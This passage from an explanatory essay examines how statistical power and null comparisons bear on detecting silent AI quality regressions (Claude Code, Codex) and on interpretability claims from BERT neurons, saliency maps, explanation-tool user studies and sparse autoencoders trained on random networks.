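| 0.8% | 0.16 | 6% | about 775,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 | 54% | about 2,000 |
| 100% | 20 | almost 100% | about 60 |

An ordinary evaluation would therefore almost certainly have missed the bug for most of August, so a score with no significant fall would have been no reason to doubt the users. Even in the worst hour, an evaluation would have had little better than an even chance of detecting it. Comparing the runs question by question would reduce the numbers in the last column, but the first of them would still be impractically large.

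The last row describes a tester who sends every question to the faulty servers. Sixty questions are then enough, so knowing where to look can help more than adding hundreds of thousands of questions. If the tester sends every question to healthy servers, the power stays at 5% no matter how many there are. Anthropic planned improvements that address both problems. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the system, and it decided to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

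Making an alarm more sensitive also produces more false alarms. A company that tests a model every day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year. If it allows only one false alarm in 1,000 days, its chance of detecting the 3.2-point fall in a single day's test drops from 54% to 9%. Combining several days' results works well for a lasting decline but less well for one that peaks within an hour.

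### Later complaints about Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. The Codex team reported finding several small problems, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). One of these, a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

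The team also searched for links between how many users kept using Codex each hour and many conditions, such as the time of day, the software version and the type of hardware. A search like this can easily produce a chance correlation. But separate evaluations on each type of hardware also showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, so chance is a less likely explanation. OpenAI removed those machines.

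Some of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex. More sessions had become so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and evaluations confirmed that its performance fell with each summary. Users also connected Codex to more external tools. Users could therefore be right that their results were getting worse even if the model had not changed.

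According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the investigation missed a bug that entered Codex in a release on 1 October 2025 and was still there when OpenAI published its findings. The user reported the bug, with measurements, in January 2026. It can't explain the earliest complaints, which were about the period around the launch of a new Codex model on 15 September, but it does show why failing to find a large problem doesn't prove that none exists.

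Anthropic had another such episode in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's programming tool. Anthropic again found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation, and its evaluations at first didn't reproduce the problems, though low statistical power was not the only reason.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the model did by default, so that users would wait less. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality, but it judged the gain in speed worth the loss. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A test can't detect this bug unless it leaves a session idle that long, however many questions it contains.

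The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing had shown no drop in performance. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

That drop could have been a selection effect, since it came from one evaluation in a broad set. Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or the standard error of the drop. But the same drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Withdrawing one sentence was also a small change, so it made sense to act before the evidence was conclusive.

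Outside measurements need the same scrutiny, even when a decline is known to be real. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that one security firm found a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. To judge that number, a reader would need to know how much the firm's measure normally varies from month to month.

Nolan also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of programming tasks, "up from" 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Detecting a true one-point difference with 80% power would take about 31,000 tasks per model. The figures are also for different models, so even a precisely measured difference would not show that Claude Code got worse during March and April.

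## What people saw in BERT's neurons and in random directions

In their 2021 paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested how well people can interpret a neuron by reading the text that activates it most, with random data for comparison. BERT, an early language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into lists of numbers that other programs can use, for example to sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

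BERT adds a marker to the start of every sentence, and researchers often treat the final layer's 768 activations for this marker, one per neuron, as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated these summaries for 624,712 sentences from four collections, one of questions from the website Quora, two of text from Wikipedia, and one of sentences from online novels. They then sorted each collection by the activation of a chosen neuron and read the top ten sentences.

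### Neuron 221

The top sentences for neuron 221 followed different patterns in different datasets. Among the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader who saw only these would probably conclude that the neuron detects song titles or questions worded this way. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences were about a planned football stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a new contract for the band Queen, and all three began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

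Each collection on its own suggests a clear meaning for neuron 221, but the three meanings have nothing in common. Other neurons also showed different patterns in different collections. Readers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, after Bolukbasi and colleagues merged descriptions that meant the same thing. This average slightly overstates the disagreement between collections, because ten sentences from a single collection can share more than one pattern.

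### The blind test

A random direction is a mixture of all 768 activations. If a sentence's activations are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*₇₆₈, its score in the direction *v* is

*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈,

where the weights *v* are random numbers. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the score is just the activation of one neuron. There is no reason to expect a random mixture to stand for a concept that BERT has learned, so random directions are a null comparison for neurons.

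The annotators, who seem to have been the researchers themselves, read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

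| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Random directions did as well as neurons. Their patterns were equally strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 5.1 for random sentences. Someone who compared the neurons only with random sentences would think the method worked, because the gap of 66 percentage points is more than six standard errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that in this setting a convincing description does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

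The survey also notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the difference between neurons and random directions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true difference could range from an advantage of almost 20 points for neurons to a slightly larger disadvantage. Even a large advantage wouldn't make the method very informative. If annotators found a pattern for every meaningful neuron and for 82% of meaningless ones, finding a pattern would multiply the odds that a neuron is meaningful by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

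The annotators were more careful with random data than Malkiel's friend was with the coin-flip chart. They agreed on a pattern in only four of the 29 random sets. Individually they were less reliable, reporting a pattern in 19 of 58 separate judgements, or about one in three. If two people make such errors independently, both will report a pattern in about three of 29 sets, which is close to the actual four. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the four to topics common in the collections, but coincidence could explain most of them.

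The annotators also differed in how readily they reported patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. Requiring two people to agree is therefore a useful precaution. It lowered the rate for random sentences from 33% to 14%, but the rate for neurons only from 84% to 80%. It doesn't help distinguish neurons from random directions, because two people will agree about a real pattern in either.

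### Why random directions seem to have a meaning

The sentences that score highest in a random direction usually have something in common. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they get similar scores in any direction. If a question about song lyrics has the highest score, other questions about song lyrics will probably score nearly as high. The random weights determine which group of sentences scores highest, but the similarity within the group comes from what BERT has learned. Similarly, in a coin-flip chart, a high price on one day makes high prices on the neighbouring days likely.

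Someone who notices that ten sentences are all about songs has found a real pattern in the sentences, unlike a chartist who sees a trend in coin flips. The only mistake is concluding that the neuron encodes songs.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how closely the top sentences in a set resembled one another with how closely they resembled their nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The overlap, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from this clustering. The result links patterns to clustering, but both scores are so low that it is hard to tell how far clustering explains the patterns.

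Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion, because a sentence whose activations are far from the average has an extreme score in many directions. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of the top places. Several neurons seemed to respond to quotation marks inside quotation marks, probably because the same few odd questions kept appearing. But the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of questions, so unusual sentences can't fully explain it.

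BERT's neurons may still carry information. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily rarer from one group to the next. If the groups were in random order, this would happen 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, it happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but if the collections were independent, chance would produce this for fewer than one pair in a million.

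Some neurons therefore do track certain words across different kinds of text, mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "she". A person who reads ten sentences is unlikely to notice this, because such words appear everywhere. The 1.7% is a weaker null comparison than a random direction, which might track common words just as well. The result is evidence that BERT's activations contain consistent information about words, but not that single neurons are the right units to study.

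### Testing a description on a second dataset

Suppose Quora questions about songs have an average score of 3 along a random direction, those about cooking 1 and those about exams −2. On Wikipedia, sentences about battles average 4, those about songs 2 and those about towns 0. Someone who reads the top Quora questions will find only songs and conclude that the direction represents music. Adding another million Quora questions won't correct this, because songs will still be at the top. But the top Wikipedia sentences are about battles, even though Wikipedia has plenty of sentences about songs. If the direction represented music, those sentences would come first.

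The test works well on BERT because sentences from different collections occupy different regions of the space of possible activations. A simple classifier could accurately identify which of the four collections a sentence came from using its activations. Sentences at the edge of one region are therefore likely to be about different things from those at the edge of another, unless the neuron really encodes a single concept.

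A correct description can also fail the test if the second dataset contains no examples of the concept. A neuron that detects song titles would have nothing to respond to in a collection of legal contracts, and the ten contracts that activated it most would suggest some other meaning. The failure is stronger evidence against the description if the second dataset does contain examples and the neuron doesn't respond to them. Even then, the description may be partly right, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues say only that the neurons encode something much more complex than a single concept.

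*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests that the illusion also arose because the annotators looked only at the sentences with the highest activations. This shows whether the sentences that activate a neuron fit its description, but not whether the neuron responds to other sentences that fit. For example, the ten sentences that most activate neuron 221 may all be questions about songs, even if thousands of other song questions barely activate it. A researcher can check this without a second dataset by collecting song questions and measuring how strongly each one activates the neuron.

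Having people judge a wider range of inputs costs more, because most inputs have little to do with any one neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to cut this cost about thirtyfold by choosing the most informative inputs for crowd workers to label. Cheaper labelling matters because large models have far more neurons than people can examine, and researchers now often ask language models to write descriptions of them.

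*Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI models scientifically, recommends a more demanding test. An explanation should predict what happens when researchers change the data to preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. For neuron 221, they could write some questions about songs that don't ask what the song means, and others that ask what a poem means. If only the poem questions activated the neuron, it would be responding to the wording rather than to songs.

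### Image explanations from randomised networks

People can make the same kind of mistake with pictures. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of making these maps. The test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially as this happens.

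The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Two simpler methods, gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their maps did change. Some other methods gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several layers had been randomised. But these maps also mark each pixel as evidence for or against the decision, and those marks became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. A person judging by eye would notice the bird and probably miss the change in the marks.

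The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value, so the outlines in the photograph carry over into the map. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A viewer who sees a highlighted bird may believe that the network relied on the bird, when the outline comes only from the photograph.

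In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some of their saliency maps still highlighted a handwritten digit in a plausible way. The researchers think an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones, but they didn't test this with analysts, so their study doesn't show how often it would happen.

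*Feature salience* (2026) reports a similar problem in trained networks. The experiments used photographs with watermarks, which helped to predict the right answer in some training sets but not in others. Every method gave the watermarks high importance scores, even for networks trained on images without any. Conspicuous parts of the image scored highly whatever the network had learned.

### Data scientists and their tools

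In the 2020 paper *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular interpretability tools. Both chart how much each input, such as age or education, affects a model's predictions. The researchers planted errors in census data on income. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts.

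Eleven data scientists answered questions about six common problems with data and models, and recognised only 2.5 of them on average. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Chartists explain formations in a similar way, although this spike was really in the data.

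Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and showed about half of them false charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts were just as confident in the explanations as those who saw the real ones, and just as willing to deploy the model. With about 100 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

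The false charts did make people less confident that the model was reasonable. Many apparently noticed that something was wrong but blamed the model instead of the chart. That is a sensible reaction for someone who trusts the tool, since a model that really relied on such inputs would be a bad one. Their willingness to use the model anyway is harder to defend.

At most 5.6% of the people in the survey could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use, so training may help.

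Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, obtained a similar result with 21 people, most of them computer science students. Weber planted two faults in data on Californian house prices, one by swapping the labels for longitude and the number of households. In the resulting charts, a house's latitude appeared to matter a great deal and its longitude hardly at all. Only two participants found a fault using one tool and only one using the other, but most rated the explanations plausible.

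These studies don't show whether people would have done better without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a control group in an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those who used charts like the ones in the earlier survey spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Interactive tools, which they had hoped would encourage more careful thought, did not help.

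### Empty and uninformative explanations

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Explanations made the reviewers more confident but no more accurate. The control group saw no explanations, so the extra confidence might have come from the explanations' content or just from seeing a chart beside the case.

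In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) dealt with this by adding a group that received empty explanations. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for various imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. After each practice question, a third of the participants received a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long life ahead should claim later. Another third received an empty one, such as that the correct age would bring the most money. The rest received no explanation.

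In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had received empty ones and 2.9 for those who had received none. The groups given useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people learned anything from an explanation.

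It is less clear that people prefer an empty explanation to none. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), an earlier study of chess puzzles by the same researchers, concludes that almost any explanation increases satisfaction. In the pension study, however, people given empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice than people given none.

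People's confidence is sometimes a better guide to their accuracy. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out which of four goals an AI agent was pursuing. With one type of explanation, the more confident participants were also more accurate. Participants found another type just as easy to understand, but their accuracy with it was about 20 percentage points lower.

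Doctors' experience with saliency maps also shows that passing a randomisation test isn't enough. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their diagnoses were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The maps came from SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method that had passed such a test, because its maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of the maps, 31% were changed for the worse.

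Unlike an empty explanation, which adds nothing, a random direction in BERT gives the reader a definite but misleading pattern. Shymanski and colleagues treat random or false explanations as a separate case and consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw the words a model had used to identify a review as fake. When they couldn't see why a word mattered, some ignored it and others made up a reason that had nothing to do with how the model worked.

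The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) come closest to using random explanations as a control. Participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions from examples, with about 30 people in each condition. One group saw maps of the parts of each image the classifier had used, another saw no maps, and a third saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous, which a program had made without using the classifier. People with these uninformative maps predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people with no maps, so they had evidently taken the maps seriously.

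## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them and score the descriptions automatically. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score is evidence that the network has learned anything. They ran the whole procedure on language models with random weights, and the descriptions often scored about as well as those for trained models.

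### From activations to a score

The researchers studied five models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They ran 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of web text through each model and recorded the activations at several layers, such as every fourth layer of the largest model. For each of these layers, they trained an autoencoder to rebuild each token's activations from only 32 features. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were activations per token, or about 262,000 features for the largest model.

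They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder and asked a language model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights) to describe each one based on passages that strongly activated it. They scored each description with a test called fuzzing, in which the same model read passages with certain words marked. The marked words activated the feature in only some of the passages, and the model had to use the description to judge which ones.

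The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a feature is active only on the word "vegetables" and the description says so, the model can sort the passages almost without error. The procedure doesn't check whether the network had to learn anything to respond to that word.

### Five versions of each model

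A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, which its layers then transform. For each Pythia model, Heap and colleagues compared five versions that differ in their embeddings and other weights.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, but fixed for each token | Random |
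| Untrained | Random starting values | Random starting values |
| Control | New random numbers at every occurrence | Learned |

Re-randomising a model meant replacing each block of weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. The re-randomised networks therefore keep a trace of training in the typical size of their weights. The untrained version has no such trace because it is the model before its first training step.

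In the control, the word "vegetables" gets a different list of numbers every time it occurs, so nothing in the activations consistently identifies it. Heap and colleagues expected the descriptions to score no better than chance on this control.

### Where the scores overlapped

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed in larger models. A different scoring test, in which the language model judges whole passages without marked words, gave similar results, as did autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

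Heap and colleagues also list the scores of individual features picked at random from the largest model. Sixteen features from the trained version average 0.85, compared with 0.87 for both re-randomised versions and 0.49 for the control. The trained and re-randomised averages each have a standard error of about 0.03, so they are indistinguishable.

Some of the random networks' features are very easy to describe. One is active on the ampersand and has a perfect score of 1.000. Another responds to "vegetables" and scores 0.960. A third responds to several unrelated words. Its description lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", with an attempt to interpret each. It still scores 0.915, because the scoring model only needs to recognise the words.

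Descriptions can also make a feature sound deeper than it is. Llama described one feature of a random network as relating to parts of the body, things a person holds and the actions people take with them. The feature responds to the word "hand", and three of its five example passages contain the phrase "on the other hand". The description still scores 0.917 because it is enough to pick out "hand" from other marked words. Someone who read only the description and the score might conclude that the network had a concept of manual action.

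It isn't clear why larger models gave higher scores. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders have room for more specific features. The autoencoder for the smallest model has about 33,000 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, whereas the autoencoder for the largest model has enough for five per token. But when they tried an autoencoder with 1/32 as many features on the one-billion-weight model, it rebuilt the activations much less accurately, yet the descriptions of its features scored about the same. The number of features is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

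### Why random networks have describable features

The descriptions succeed for the fully re-randomised network, which has meaningless weights but gives each word the same embedding every time, and fail for the control, which has learned weights but no consistent embeddings. A high score therefore seems to require that the network can distinguish between words consistently, which it can do without training.

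Text already has the kind of structure that an autoencoder looks for. Any one word or topic is absent from most passages, so a passage can be represented by a long list *z* that is almost all zeros. Suppose a network's input is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* packs that long list into a shorter one. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

Multiplying *x* by *W* leaves the same entries of *z* active and changes only the directions that represent them, from *D* to *WD*. An autoencoder that can find the entries in *x* has a good chance of finding them in *Wx*. Pythia models also add each layer's output to a running total that begins with the embedding, so some trace of the original word can survive after many random layers.

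Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks. Sparse structure in the data appeared to survive. Data without this structure also became easier to rebuild from a few features, so a random network may create some sparsity as well as preserve it. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

Either way, the "vegetables" feature tracks a real pattern in the text, as the random directions in BERT do, but the network did not learn it.

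### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, even if the scores were similar. As a rough measure of this, they calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ.

A feature's entropy is zero if it responds to a single token and log 2 if its activity is split evenly between two, and it rises further as more tokens share the activity. The published values seem to be rescaled, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

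The table averages the individual features listed for the largest model, with eight features behind each number.

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

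In the early layers, the trained and random networks have similar entropy. In the later layers, the trained network's features respond to many more tokens, while those of the random networks still respond to one or a few. The larger samples that Heap and colleagues plotted show the same trend.

Only the trained network has features that respond to many different tokens and can still be described. For example, one of its features in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900, responds to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. The control's features also have high entropy, but they are active on a jumble of tokens that no description fits, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning.

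In the later layers, the random networks score higher than the trained one. Each average covers eight features, and the gap is only about two standard errors, but a real difference would make sense if abstract features are harder to describe than single words. Someone who ranked networks by this score could therefore prefer a random network to the trained one.

Entropy is still a crude measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river would have an entropy of zero, although the network must use context to identify that meaning.

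### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. Their test measures what the autoencoder's training contributes, but it can't show whether the language model has learned anything.

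An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder but kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

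The table gives their results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession; guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

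| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single frozen version does as well as the trained autoencoder on every measure. Choosing the best frozen version for each measure overstates their performance, as reporting only the best of several runs does for a model. Across all their experiments, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained. Still,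 the frozen versions come surprisingly close, which is enough to show that a respectable score is weak evidence of learned features.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder direction can therefore keep the required similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any meaningful direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 could be enough to do well on these tests.

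They report a description score of 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the trained one. The score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a feature's description, whether a passage activates the feature. It depends only on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, confirmed that the score does not depend on the decoder by shuffling the decoder of a trained autoencoder, which left its description score at 0.790. The version with a frozen encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

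Chanin also tested an autoencoder with both parts random, adjusted to have about as many active features as a trained one. Its description score was 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained one, and its editing score was 0.291, compared with 0.697, so the benchmarks can distinguish a completely random autoencoder from a trained one. But it still scored 0.744 on a probing test where the trained one scored 0.858, and Chanin warns that someone who saw only the 0.744 might think the autoencoder was weak but meaningful.

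Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

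### Noise in autoencoder benchmarks

Small differences between autoencoders may also be chance. Chanin ran a standard set of benchmarks five times on one trained autoencoder, changing only the benchmark's seed. The description score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin multiplies the standard deviation by 3.93 to get the smallest difference between two single scores that is significant at the 5% level, which is about 0.016 for description scores. The factor is larger than usual because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

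Much of this noise comes from the choice of features to describe. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. With 200 randomly chosen features it was about 0.010, so two runs on the same autoencoder would typically differ by 0.014. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 features and ran the description test once. Their scoring differs from Chanin's in some details, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 could easily be noise. Their test could have missed a small real advantage for the trained autoencoder.

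Other benchmarks are much noisier. Targeted probe perturbation, for example, deletes the features most closely linked to one concept and checks whether other concepts remain. With 50 features deleted, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be significant.

Retraining the autoencoder adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, using three seeds for each. The choice of variant explained clearly more of the variation than chance would on only seven of the 34 measures. The description score was not one of the seven, though it showed weak signs of a difference between variants.

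On nine of the 34 measures, a different variant looked best with each of the three seeds. Three random picks from four variants are all different 37.5% of the time, so if every measure were pure noise, this would happen on about 13 measures, more than the nine observed. Chanin makes the same calculation and treats the nine cases only as an illustration.

Some benchmarks have faults that repeating them can't fix. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features of artificial data, but it ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on this benchmark.

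Another way to judge features is to see whether they reappear when the autoencoder is trained again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The figure depends on the set-up. Chanin cites an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features were shared.

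Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from GPT-2 damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

Even so, the unstable features are not pure noise, because together they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differ. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore be an arbitrary way of dividing up real structure in the activations.

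### The case for features of trained networks

Earlier work did find differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which description scores differed clearly between trained and random single-layer language models. This fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap was wider in small models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who used autoencoders and found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on records of chess games than in random networks.

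The difference between chess and text may explain this. Heap and colleagues point out that a meaningful idea in text often corresponds to a rare word, which even a random network preserves. A useful chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, need not be rare and depends on the positions of several pieces. A random network is less likely to make such a concept easy to find. Testing language models on concepts that no single word reveals might therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones better than the usual score does.

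Average scores can also be equal when one network's features are more meaningful than the other's. Suppose 60 of a trained network's 100 features track single words and the other 40 track something it has learned, while all 100 of a random network's features track single words. If every description scores 0.9, both networks average 0.9.

Heap and colleagues say their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features. The first version of their paper was called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title makes it clearer that they are criticizing the scores. Korznikov and colleagues also present their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

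A researcher who claims that a model uses a particular feature therefore needs evidence beyond the feature's description score. One option is to remove the feature and see whether the model's predictions get worse in the way the description implies. If removing the surname feature made the model worse at predicting the rest of a surname but no worse at predicting other words, that would be good evidence that the model uses it. A random network could not produce this result because it can't predict surnames.

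## Probes that succeed on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found what looked like a response in its brain. They describe the experiment in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The fish was already dead when they got it from a market an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

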